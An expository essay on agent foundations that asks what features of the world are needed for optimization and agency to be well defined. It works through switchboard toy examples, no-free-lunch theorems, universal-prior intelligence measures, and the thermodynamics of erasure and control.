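# What the world must be like for optimization and agency to be well defined

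## What optimization and agency are, and where their definitions turn circular

Optimization, as theorists of agency broadly use the word, means steering a system into a small part of the range of states it could occupy. A gradient-descent program does this to a number in a computer's memory, and a building crew does it to a pile of timber. An agent does it on purpose, taking in information about its surroundings and choosing actions based on what it expects them to do. Computer scientists and engineers use "optimization" more narrowly, for tasks such as finding the minimum of a function or getting more nails out of a factory. Theorists hope that one broad definition will cover all of these uses, along with evolution and human planning. Nobody has yet produced a formal definition that everyone accepts, as Dovetail's *Defining optimization* acknowledges. Dovetail is Alex Altair's research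 group in agent foundations, the field that looks for a mathematical account of what agents are.

These descriptions depend not only on the thing that steers but also on features of the world around it, and a world could lack any of those features. "A small part of the range" requires a range and a way to tell small parts from large ones. "Steering" requires an earlier and a later time, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. "On purpose" requires someone to have the purpose, and a boundary between that someone and everything else.

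### A board of ten switches

Suppose a board has ten switches in a row, each up or down. A state of the board is one setting of all ten, so the state space, the set of all states, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members. Once a second, a mechanism lowers the leftmost raised switch among the first seven, if there is one. It never touches the last three. The sequence of states the board passes through is its trajectory. From any starting state, the first seven switches are all down within seven seconds, and the last three stay as they started. Every trajectory therefore ends in one of 8 states. A set of states that trajectories approach and then stay in is called an attractor, and the starting states that lead there are its basin. Here the 8 final states form an attractor whose basin is the entire state space.

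Calling 8 states "few" requires a measure, which assigns a size or probability to sets of states. The obvious measure weights every state equally, which makes the attractor 1/128 of the whole. A measure also lets us define entropy, the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) needed to specify the detailed state, given what we hold fixed about it. Someone who knows nothing about the starting position needs ten bits. Seven seconds later they need only three, because only the last three switches are still in doubt. The toy rule leaves out the thermodynamics needed to explain where the other seven bits went.

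### Three definitions of optimization

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defines a number. He starts from a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, and a measure on the outcomes. Add up all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, divide by the size of the whole space, and take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal. The result is optimization power in bits. Suppose someone prefers boards with fewer of the first seven switches up and doesn't care about the last three. The board ends among the best 8 of 1,024 equally weighted states, and those 8 tie. So the fraction is 8/1,024 = 1/128, and log₂ 128 = 7 bits. (If the ranking broke the ties, the very best state would score 10 bits and the eighth best would still score 7.)

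This measures how improbable an outcome this good would be without optimization, but not how much effort it took. One commenter on the post objected that the formula doesn't include the number of trials. Another pointed out that climbing a single hill can score the same as finding the highest peak among many, which seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was only integrating over a measure, not describing how hard a space is to search by any particular method.

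Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization without preferences, by looking at the whole physical system, including both the optimizer and what it optimizes. He calls a system optimizing if it tends to evolve from any state in a broad basin towards a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when someone perturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone stops it midway with a debugger and overwrites the current guess, it still arrives at the same answer. Billiard balls fail the test, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails too, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A bottle cap keeps water in a small region, but it also fails because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, so the target is no smaller than the basin. The switchboard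 passes because the mechanism lowers a switch again if someone pushes it back up, which takes one more second.

Flint insists that the description of a system include its machinery. For the switchboard, this means that a state includes the condition of the mechanism. States in which the mechanism has jammed no longer lead to the target, so the basin shrinks to the states in which it works. Flint grades optimizing systems on three properties: robustness, the range and size of the disturbances they survive; duality, how cleanly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on; and retargetability, whether a microscopic change would send them just as reliably to a different target. A robot that moves a vase has high duality and retargetability, though one flipped bit in its memory may disable it. A tree has almost no duality, and to change the shape of its leaves one would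 have to edit the genes in all its cells at once. One would naturally call the robot an optimizer, because it is a part of the system to which one can attribute the optimization. Flint thinks that one can't in general expect to find such a part.

The two definitions treat luck differently. A random shake of the board leaves the first seven switches all down about once in 128 tries. Yudkowsky's formula gives that outcome seven bits, which he would treat as evidence of an optimizer but not proof. By Flint's definition, there was no optimizing system, because the next shake undoes the result.

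Altair uses Yudkowsky's calculation but doesn't require a mind. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) defines optimization as movement up an ordering of states over time. Altair doesn't call this a preference ordering because nobody has to hold the preference. A probe rolling to the bottom of a crater counts as optimization. The absolute optimization of a state is the logarithm of one over the probability of landing at least that high in the ordering. With eight equally likely states in a line, the top one has 3 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability of landing at least that high. Altair is somewhat uneasy that a state in the middle of the ordering already gets one bit, and he expects relative optimization, the difference between two states' absolute optimization, to be the useful quantity.

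When the switchboard starts with all ten switches up, its first second adds about 0.01 bit, because 127/128 of all states are at least as good as the new one. Its last second adds 3 bits, raising the total from 4 to 7. The two movements are mechanically the same, and only the measure makes them so unequal. Without a measure, an ordering of states and an ordering of times are still enough to define whether a trajectory goes up. But according to Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization*, there is then no general way to compare how strongly two trajectories optimize. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering with nothing like a utility or value attached to the states is quite limiting, and questions how useful the definition is.

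### What an agent adds

A ball in a valley satisfies both Flint's and Altair's definitions of optimization, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Dovetail's *Agent* describes an agent as having five parts: a boundary that separates it from its environment, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning or search, that chooses actions using the model and the values.

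The argument for these parts starts from behaviour. Suppose that something pushes the world up an ordering of states, and would do so in any of a wide variety of environments. It must have outputs, because it needs some way to affect the environment. Actions that move the world up the ordering in one environment will move it down in another, so no fixed sequence of actions works in all of them, and it must get information about which environment it is in. To choose actions using that information, it needs some kind of model.

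This argument is a sketch, not a proof. It shows most clearly that a successful policy, a rule from past observations to actions, must depend on those observations. It gives weaker support to the claim that the policy comes from something with a model and values inside, because an enormous table of responses would also depend on what it received. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) lists that second claim among the open problems. Dovetail also doesn't expect a real agent's parts to be sharply defined. The boundary may be fuzzy and the model mixed up with the planning, so Dovetail plans to define an ideal agent first and then count real things as agents by how far they differ from it.

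### Four circles

Each of these definitions takes a target, a baseline, a boundary or a measure as given. The definition can become circular when we try to explain where that given comes from.

Systems don't come with an ordering of their states, so an observer has to infer the target from what the system does, and then every trajectory hits one. If the switchboard's state at the end of the observation is declared the best, the score is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits for any board under any rule. That is three bits more than the mechanism scores when the target isn't chosen after the fact. *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), also by Altair, presents this as a paradox and adds that continuous systems make it worse, since a single state there has probability zero and the score is infinite. Choices raise the same problem, because some utility function fits any sequence of them. Yudkowsky had already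 illustrated the difficulty with thirty coin flips that give a random-looking string. How does one know that no mind wanted exactly that string? He and Altair both answer, roughly, that a target counts only if its description is shorter than the score for hitting it.

Yudkowsky's probability is the probability in the absence of optimization, so calculating it requires imagining the world without the optimizer but otherwise unchanged. Even for ten switches, it isn't obvious what removing the optimizer means. If the mechanism is taken away, the switches stay where they were, and a board that began with the first seven down scores zero bits, but if random shaking replaces the mechanism, the same board scores seven. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the baseline as what we expect if we don't act, or if we take some default action, which already assumes an actor. The theorist Abram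 Demski, in a passage that Altair quotes in order to answer it, suspects that any explicit procedure would involve an "agency detector", because one must identify the agent before one can selectively forget it. Altair would instead compare a trajectory with the average over all possible trajectories, though he grants that this requires a measure over trajectories.

The boundary of the agent raises a similar problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from an environment it acts on from outside. In their main example, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model AIXI, the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, each a function of the history so far. This model doesn't determine whether a given atom belongs to the agent or the environment, since the environment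 is whatever is not the agent, and the agent is whatever acts on the environment. Flint can't find the engine of optimization in a growing tree, because the DNA is in every cell and does nothing without the cell's machinery. The researcher Daniel Filan raises the puzzle of whether a man's liver is optimizing his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without it. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. His view removes the question for optimizing systems, but anyone who wants to talk about agents still has to draw the boundary, unless the physics of locality and weak coupling happens to determine it.

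Whether a target counts as small also depends on the probabilities we assign and the variables we use. If the switches hang loose, so that each falls down nine times in ten, the first seven are all down with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and the outcome that scored seven bits scores about one. If we instead add to the description three more switches that the mechanism resets to "down" every second, there are 8,192 states, the target still has 8, and the score rises to ten bits. Altair considers a rocket that carries samples home from a distant planet. One could spread the probability evenly over all the space between the planet and home, over the outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or over the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The more one assumes, the less surprising the safe arrival becomes. The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of probabilities.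 Yudkowsky notes that forcing an unknown switch to 1 moves a bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, and that this counts as progress only because we care about the switch and not the photon. So some agent has picked the measure and the variables, unless the world has large-scale variables that any observer would pick.

Some of these problems are more serious than others. Dovetail regards the trivial target as something a good definition has to clear up, not as a serious challenge. If one accepts Altair's averaging, the baseline problem largely becomes the problem of choosing a measure. The boundary problem is serious for agents but doesn't affect Flint's optimizing systems.

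### What "needed" can mean

This kind of circularity is harmless if the world determines the missing piece, so that nobody has to choose it. In his agenda, Altair asks whether specific properties of our universe help to develop a richer theory of optimization and agents. He names locality (things act directly only on what is near them), conservation of energy, non-decreasing entropy, and ergodicity. A system is ergodic when its typical trajectories spend time in each region in proportion to the region's size.

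He offers no answer there, and his examples don't clearly support the same one. Ergodicity seems to be an obstacle to optimization, because an ergodic board with 1,024 equally weighted states would spend 8/1,024 of its time, less than one percent, in the target set, whatever its starting state. Yet physical laws are often ergodic, as Dovetail remarks, and we still see optimization, so perhaps it can only be a temporary property of a trajectory. Flint reaches a similar conclusion from entropy, since any of his systems would end as a uniform gas if sealed in a chamber for long enough. He suggests either giving each system an outside power source or requiring only that it tend towards its target up to some time T.

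Altair's question is difficult partly because a feature of the world can be "needed" in quite different senses. A definition condition is a feature without which a definition has no meaning. Dovetail's *Optimization* presents several of these almost as a sequence of steps. Speaking of an optimizing system requires an ordering of states, counting bits requires a probability measure, and attributing the optimization to a region, so that the region can be called an optimizer, requires locality. Which features count depends on the definition, since Yudkowsky's bits require a measure but Altair's bare ordering does not.

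An existence condition is a feature without which the definition still makes sense but nothing satisfies it. A gas at equilibrium, for example, has states and trajectories, so the definition applies to it, but it contains no optimizing system. Flint reasons similarly about the universe as a whole. Nearly all of its possible configurations are already at or close to maximum entropy, so if maximum entropy were its target, the target would fill almost the entire basin. At most, he says, the universe is an extremely weak optimizing system.

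Detection conditions are the features that let an observer tell that a system satisfies the definition. Dovetail separates the question of whether a system optimizes from the question of how to tell, since a definition may settle the first without giving anyone a practical way to answer the second. Yudkowsky's advice on when to regard something as an optimizer, which he calls epistemic, concerns the second question. The description is useful when we can't predict the steps but can predict a narrow final outcome. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need it even for humans, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. One of his readers cautioned that an improbable outcome isn't always evidence of an optimizer. An outcome of 10 bits or better has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without one, but if any optimizer in the vicinity would have achieved at least 100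 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was none.

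## Regularity: why no search method beats chance in a patternless world

An optimizer that searches has to use the results of its earlier tries to decide what to try next. This helps only if the places it has tried resemble, in some regular way, the places it hasn't. For the simple case of a searcher that tests points one at a time, computer scientists have shown that without such regularity, no method does better on average than picking points at random.

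### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start with a finite set of points and a finite set of values. A problem is a function that assigns a value to every point. A search method chooses each point using only the points it has already tried and their values, and it never tries the same point twice. Its performance can be any quantity that depends only on the sequence of values it has found, such as the best value after m tries.

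For any two methods a and b, any number of tries m and any sequence of values d, the theorem states that

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all functions f. On average over all functions, then, every method performs equally well. Someone looking for a maximum does as well by walking downhill as by walking uphill, and as well by picking points at random as by either.

The proof considers one try at a time. If there are k possible values, each of them occurs at the first point tried in exactly 1/k of all functions, whichever point that is. Once the method has tried several points, consider the functions that agree with the values it has seen. Among these, every combination of values at the untried points occurs exactly once. So each value occurs at the next point in 1/k of these functions, whichever untried point the method picks and whatever values it has already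 seen.

We can check this by hand with three points, each with value 0 or 1. There are 8 possible functions, written 000, 001 and so on up to 111. A method that tries two points fails to find a 1 only when both are 0, which is true of 2 functions, so it succeeds on the other 6. This is true even if the method uses the first value to choose the second point.

If only the four non-decreasing functions can occur (000, 001, 011 and 111), starting at the last point finds a 1 immediately in 3 of 4 cases, while starting at the first point does so in only 1 of 4. On the other four functions (010, 100, 101 and 110), the rates are reversed. Over all eight, each choice succeeds half the time. Wolpert and Macready describe the general result that a method's gains on one class of problems are offset by its losses on the rest.

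Under the theorem, searches can still succeed in a patternless world. Thomas English points out that good values in a highly random function are as common and as evenly spread as bad ones, so random sampling finds them quickly. A method can also succeed on a particular function by luck, as when one that starts in the middle finds the 1 in 010 at once. Two methods with the same average can still differ, since one may beat the other by a lot on a few functions and lose slightly on many.

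Choosing a search method by its track record doesn't help either. Wolpert and Macready also hold one function fixed and average over search methods. On that average, running two methods for a while and continuing with the more successful one does no better than continuing with the less successful one.

The ten-switch board shows how much difference regularity can make. Suppose a searcher can try any setting of the switches and see its score, and 8 of the 1,024 settings share the top score. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that when n of N points are best, any method needs an average of (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries to find one of them, averaged over all functions with n best points. Here that is 1,025/9, or about 114 tries. But if the score is the number of the first seven switches that are down, the searcher can flip those seven one at a time,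 keep each flip that raises the score, and finish in at most eight tries. The target is equally small in both cases, so Yudkowsky's formula gives seven bits to both. This confirms his commenters' complaint that the formula ignores the difficulty of the search.

### How little pattern it takes

The theorem also holds for averages over some smaller sets of functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, if the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods perform equally on it exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. The set {001, 010, 100} is closed, and any method has a one in three chance of finding the 1 on its first try. The set of non-decreasing functions isn't closed, because shuffling 001 can produce 010.

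Closed sets are rare. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint count them by grouping functions that take the same values in different orders. A closed set must include all of a group or none of it. With three points and values 0 or 1, there are four groups, for functions with zero, one, two or three 1s, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With eight points, 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint later extended the no-free-lunch theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. It then holds exactly when all the functions within each group are equally likely, and a distribution picked at random has probability zero of meeting this condition.

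This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it treats every set of functions as equally likely. Someone who rejects uniform averages over functions has no reason to accept one over sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint ask whether the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice, and they answer with a better argument. Suppose that some points are neighbours and others aren't, and that the values at neighbouring points always differ by less than the full range from lowest to highest. Shuffling the values can put the highest next to the lowest, which breaks this rule, so the set of functions that follow it isn't closed. A limit on the number of local minima has the same effect, provided it is below the largest number possible.

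So a very mild kind of smoothness is enough for the theorem to no longer apply. But this may guarantee only that some method beats some other method on some measure of performance. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "free appetizer".

### Is the average over all worlds relevant to ours?

A common objection is that nobody faces all functions with equal probability, so the theorem has nothing to do with real problems. Wolpert and Macready, who proved the theorem, accept the premise and write that the problems a practitioner faces certainly don't have a flat distribution. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) further supports the objection by concluding that for functions of a real number, no such theorem holds outside a few extreme cases, such as constant functions. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that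 the theorem can be a poor guide on the finite machines people use.

Wolpert and Macready reply that the existence of some structure doesn't justify any particular method. The structure has to be known and built into the method. Averaged over all possible probability distributions, each representing a different kind of structure, all methods again perform equally. In the three-point example, if a searcher knows that the values run in order but considers rising and falling equally likely, it has no reason to start at one end rather than the other, because each end has a one-half chance of holding a 1. The probability that a method gets a given result is the sum, over functions, of the probability of each function times the probability that the method gets that result on it. A method does well when it is good at the functions that are likely to occur, and Wolpert and Macready call such a method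 "aligned" with its problems.

In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the original paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian suspect that many papers would never appear if authors had to explain how their methods get around the theorem.

The objection applies to anyone who concludes from the theorem that good general-purpose search methods are impossible in practice. This section instead uses the theorem to ask what a world must be like for optimization to occur in it, and the objection doesn't affect that use. Saying that our world is unlike the uniform average amounts to saying that it has regularities, and the theorem explains why optimization needs them. In the terms of the previous section, regularity is an existence condition. One can still rank states and count bits in a patternless world, but no method will beat chance there except by luck.

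But if the uniform average is the wrong one, the objection leaves us needing another, ideally one that doesn't depend on picking a favourite kind of problem.

### Weighting worlds by simplicity

One candidate is the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff and others developed. It gives more weight to simple functions. Each function's weight is proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f), the function's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its table of values. Up to a constant factor, this weight is the probability that a universal computer will print the table when its input is a series of coin flips. A function that is zero everywhere has a very short program, so it gets a large weight. The uniform distribution, by contrast, puts nearly all its weight on functions without structure, because almost all functions have no program much shorter than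 the table itself.

Streeter showed that no free lunch fails under the universal distribution. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, prove it under simpler conditions. They consider functions on N points that are 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function for any N. There aren't enough short programs to describe all the other positions, so some need about log₂ N bits. The no-free-lunch theorem requires functions with the same values in different orders to have equal weight, but the universal distribution gives more weight to functions with shorter programs, so this condition fails for large enough N. No free lunch also fails when performance is the number of tries needed to find the maximum.

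The free lunch is small, though. For any search method that a computer can run, a short program can simulate the method on every function and print one whose maximum the method finds only on its last try. The length of this program doesn't grow with the number of points, N, so the function it prints always keeps some fixed share of the weight. The expected number of tries must therefore grow in proportion to N. Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of this result, because the fixed share can be tiny. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, it is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

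They also prove a version that covers methods no computer could run, using the same single-1 functions, which they call needles in a haystack. With a million points, about 20 bits are enough to give the needle's position, so every such function is simple. But each failed try rules out only one point, so a searcher has to try half the points on average. The universal distribution gives needles enough weight that the expected number of tries grows in proportion to N, the number of points, for every method.

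So simplicity is not the regularity a searcher needs. It works much better for prediction, because a predictor using the universal distribution makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate. A searcher learns only about the points it tries, and when it uses a try to learn more, it can't use that try on the point it currently estimates to be best. Everitt and colleagues conclude that some other criterion must separate easy functions from hard ones, but say they don't know what it should look like.

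### Scoring agents over all computable worlds

The same weighting appears in the best-known attempt to define intelligence mathematically. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the version that later papers use, the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in environment ν, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hutter's model AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the exact value in the limit, which makes it hard to turn the measure into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective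 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights.

Another problem is that the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, because K(ν) is the length of a program and that length varies with the machine that runs it. This hardly matters for prediction, since switching machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that there is no such guarantee for agents that act.

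Their main construction starts with any computable policy, however bad. They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Then they choose a machine on which this environment gets nearly all of the total weight. An agent that follows the policy sees only normal behavior, so it never gets evidence against the threat of zero reward. AIXI, using this machine, therefore follows the bad policy for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. Measured with an ordinary machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

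We can rig the measure just as easily, without changing AIXI. We can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that permanently punishes AIXI's first action and permanently rewards any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any policy that begins differently scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter prove that every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

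It is hard to rule out such machines as unnatural, because it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried giving each machine a probability according to how easily other machines can simulate it, and found that no stable assignment of probabilities exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short translation program to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The restriction might not exclude much either, since their own construction needs only short translation programs when the policy it enforces is simple.

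They trace the problem to a lack of exploration, which lets an agent keep its initial prejudices forever. They mention one class of environments, roughly those in which no mistake is permanent, where a sufficiently patient agent approaches the best possible performance. In the class of all computable environments, an agent's score still depends on somebody's choice of machine. The same circularity arose when an observer had to choose a measure before calling a target small.

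### The regularities that physics supplies

One can also ask what regularities our own world has, rather than average over all computable worlds. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) do this in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* by studying neural networks, which are programs built from many simple adjustable units. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions that take n yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 2ⁿ bits. For n above 260, this is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers classify images with a million pixels. The functions people care about must therefore be a tiny fraction of all functions, and Lin and colleagues argue that this is because of the laws of physics.

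They name four regularities: low polynomial order, locality, symmetry and hierarchy. They look for the first three mainly in the logarithm of the probability of the data, which corresponds to a physicist's formula for energy. The same counting works for scores on the switchboard. Any score for ten switches is a sum of a constant, a term for each switch that is up, a term for each pair that is up together, and so on to a term for all ten. In general this takes 1,024 coefficients.

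- Low polynomial order means that the sum stops early. If it stops at pairs, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 coefficients.
- Locality, which also matters for drawing an agent's boundary, means here that only adjacent switches interact. That leaves 9 pairs and a total of 20 coefficients.
- Symmetry means that the same rule holds everywhere. If every switch counts equally and so does every adjacent pair, 3 coefficients are left.

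A searcher that knows all this can work out the score of every setting from three tries: one with all switches down, one with a single switch up, and one with two adjacent switches up. Without any regularity, it would have to try all 1,024 settings.

Hierarchy means that the data come from a sequence of simple steps, each building on the one before. This explains why deep networks, which have many layers, are useful. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with only one hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, which is 1,024 units for ten numbers. A deep network can multiply the ten numbers two at a time, which takes nine multiplications at a little over four units each, or about forty units.

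These regularities also exclude the needles that caused trouble for the universal distribution. A needle on the switchboard has a high score only when all ten switches are in the right position, so its formula must include the term for all ten together. It has a short description but the highest possible polynomial order. In a world of low-order functions, a searcher gets partial credit for setting some of the switches correctly, but not every search is easy. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for finding the best setting of a large board, even when they have all the coefficients for single switches and pairs. This difficulty doesn't appear in the no free lunch theorem, which is about the number of tries and not computing time.

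Lin and colleagues say they are asking which functions a network can represent and with what resources, not how quickly it can learn them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) criticizes this focus. It accepts that the useful functions are a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but argues that the more interesting question is how networks find them, for instance how they get from pixels to a function that recognizes dogs. It looks for the answer in robust statistical regularities of the data, particularly correlations. Wolpert and Macready's point about alignment applies here too, because a regularity helps only a searcher that is suited to it. If the ten switches don't all count equally, a searcher that assumes they do will still calculate 1,024 scores from its three tries, but most of them may be wrong.

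## Dissipation: how reversible physical laws allow convergence on a target

An optimizing system takes many starting states to a few final ones. The microscopic laws of physics seem to forbid this because they are reversible (leaving aside disputes about quantum measurement). The complete state of an isolated system determines its past as well as its future, so two different states never lead to the same one.

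### Eight states under a reversible law

Suppose there are three switches in a row, and write 1 for up and 0 for down. Each second, every setting moves one place to the left, and the one at the left end moves to the right end. So 100 becomes 001, then 010, then 100 again. Similarly, 110 becomes 101, then 011, then 110 again. The other two states, 000 and 111, stay as they are. The law therefore permutes the eight states in four separate cycles.

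Under a reversible law on a finite number of states, every state has exactly one predecessor. If no trajectory ever leaves a target set of k states, the law sends those k states to k different states inside the set, so each member's one predecessor is already in the set. No state from outside can enter, which means that an attractor under such a law has no basin beyond itself. For example, no trajectory leaves the state 000, but a trajectory can be in 000 only if it started there.

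The ten-switch board from the first section could have an attractor because its rule is not reversible. Once the first seven switches are down, you can't tell from the board which of 128 settings they started in. If the board obeys reversible physical laws, its full physical state must include more than the ten switches.

Liouville's theorem is the continuous version of the counting argument. In classical mechanics, the complete state of a system consists of the positions and momenta of all its particles. We can treat this state as a single point in a space with many dimensions, called phase space. A region of phase space contains infinitely many points, so we measure its volume instead of counting them. According to the theorem, the region's volume stays the same as its points move.

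For each position q and its momentum p, the energy function E makes q change at the rate ∂E/∂p and p at the rate −∂E/∂q. A small region of positions and momenta expands at a rate given by the sum of ∂/∂q(∂E/∂p) and ∂/∂p(−∂E/∂q). These terms cancel, so the region's area stays the same. In a group of freely drifting particles, for example, the faster ones pull ahead, so a rectangle of positions and momenta becomes a slanted parallelogram with the same base and height, and therefore the same area. A region can stretch into long thin threads, but it can't fit inside a target with a smaller area.

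The entropy of the fully detailed state also stays constant when the dynamics preserve volume, as Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd note in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000).

### A ball that comes to rest

A ball released anywhere on the sides of a valley ends up at rest at the bottom. Its position and velocity can converge because they are only a small part of the complete state, which also includes the motion of every molecule in the ball, the ground and the air. Friction passes the ball's energy to these molecules. Balls released on the left and on the right come to rest in the same place, but they leave the molecules moving in slightly different ways, so the two complete states stay distinct even though nobody can see the difference.

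The three switches can do this on a small scale. Here the left switch counts as visible, and the other two are hidden and start down. If the visible switch starts up, the state goes from 100 to 001. If it starts down, the state stays at 000. Either way, the visible switch is down after one second, and the hidden switch on the right now holds its old setting. If someone then pushes the visible switch back up, the next step lowers it again. So the visible switch has a target, a basin larger than the target, and some resistance to disturbance, even though the law is reversible.

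This depends on the hidden switches starting down. If they start in random positions, the visible switch receives one random setting after another. Real surroundings must likewise be able to absorb the entropy that a system gives up, and they can because entropy was low in the past.

The surroundings gain vastly more entropy than the ball loses. Suppose the ball gives up one joule, roughly the potential energy a 100-gram ball loses in falling one metre. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that joule of heat raises the entropy of the surroundings by 1/300 joule per kelvin, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Someone who knew nothing about the ball's position and velocity would need only about 120 bits to specify them to one part in a million in every direction.

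Whether a target is small also depends on which states we count. The ball at rest is a tiny target if we count only the ball's positions and velocities. If we count complete states, including the molecules, far more have the ball at rest and its surroundings slightly warmer than have the ball up on the slope. Flint includes an optimizing system's machinery in its state, but if the state also includes all the heat, the target is no longer small. His definition therefore works only for a part of the world or a coarse-grained description of it, and something has to determine which coarse-graining to use.

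*algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* reaches the same conclusion from the second law of thermodynamics. Optimization can take a subsystem from many possible configurations to a few, but the information removed from the subsystem must go into the larger system around it. Having somewhere to put entropy is therefore an existence condition, in the first section's terms, in any world with reversible laws, including toy universes such as reversible cellular automata. A world with irreversible laws wouldn't need it.

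### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat that a device must give off to erase a bit. Erasing means setting the bit to 0 whatever it was before. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, the bit's entropy falls by one bit, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least one bit, which is k ln 2 in physical units, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A quantity of heat Q released at temperature T raises entropy by Q/T. So

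Q ≥ kT ln 2,

which at 300 kelvin is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The ten-switch board erases seven bits, so its mechanism must release at least 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat, which carries the missing bits into the room. Lifting a one-gram lever by a millimetre takes about 10⁻⁵ joules, roughly 500 trillion times as much, so the bound doesn't matter in practice for building switchboards.

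This minimum doesn't apply to flipping a bit, because a flip is one-to-one and can be undone. The entropy also doesn't have to leave as heat. It can go into blank memory until that memory runs out, as when the three switches got rid of a bit by moving it to a blank hidden switch.

### What a controller gains from information

A mechanism can erase bits without any information about their values, but someone who can only flip switches has to check their positions first. Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much such checking can help.

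In their model, X is the system's state before the controller acts, X′ is its state afterwards, and C is the controller's state. Each value of C selects one action, which may permute the system's states, merge some of them, or add noise. In open-loop control, C is independent of X, as with a hand brake that works the same way whatever the car is doing. In closed-loop control, or feedback, C depends on X through a sensor. H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X|C) is the average entropy of X that remains once we know C. The mutual information I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C) is how many bits of information C carries about X.

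The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ D + I(X;C),

where D is the largest entropy reduction that any of the available actions can achieve without feedback, from any initial distribution. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof.

1. Suppose that the controller is in some particular state c. It then performs one fixed action on a system about which H(X|c) bits of uncertainty remain. This is exactly what an open-loop controller would do if it started with that much uncertainty, so it removes at most D bits. Hence H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − D.
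2. Averaging over the controller's states gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − D.
3. Forgetting the controller's state can't reduce the uncertainty about the system, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Together these give H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − D. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a single random bit and a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. Both actions are permutations, so D is zero, and a controller without a sensor can't reduce the bit's entropy. A controller with a perfect sensor flips the bit whenever it is 1. The bit then always ends at 0, so its entropy falls from one bit to zero, and the controller has used exactly one bit of information.

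Now suppose that the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The controller sometimes flips a 0 and sometimes leaves a 1, so the final bit is 1 with probability 0.1. Its entropy is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The reduction and the mutual information are both 0.53 bits, so the controller achieves the largest reduction that the theorem allows with its unreliable sensor.

None of this violates the second law. Before the perfect sensor takes its reading, the system contains one random bit and the controller's memory is blank. At the end, the system is at 0 and the memory holds the random bit. Touchette and Lloyd compare such a controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by watching its molecules. To control another bit with the same memory, the controller must first erase the memory, which releases at least the heat required by Landauer's principle.

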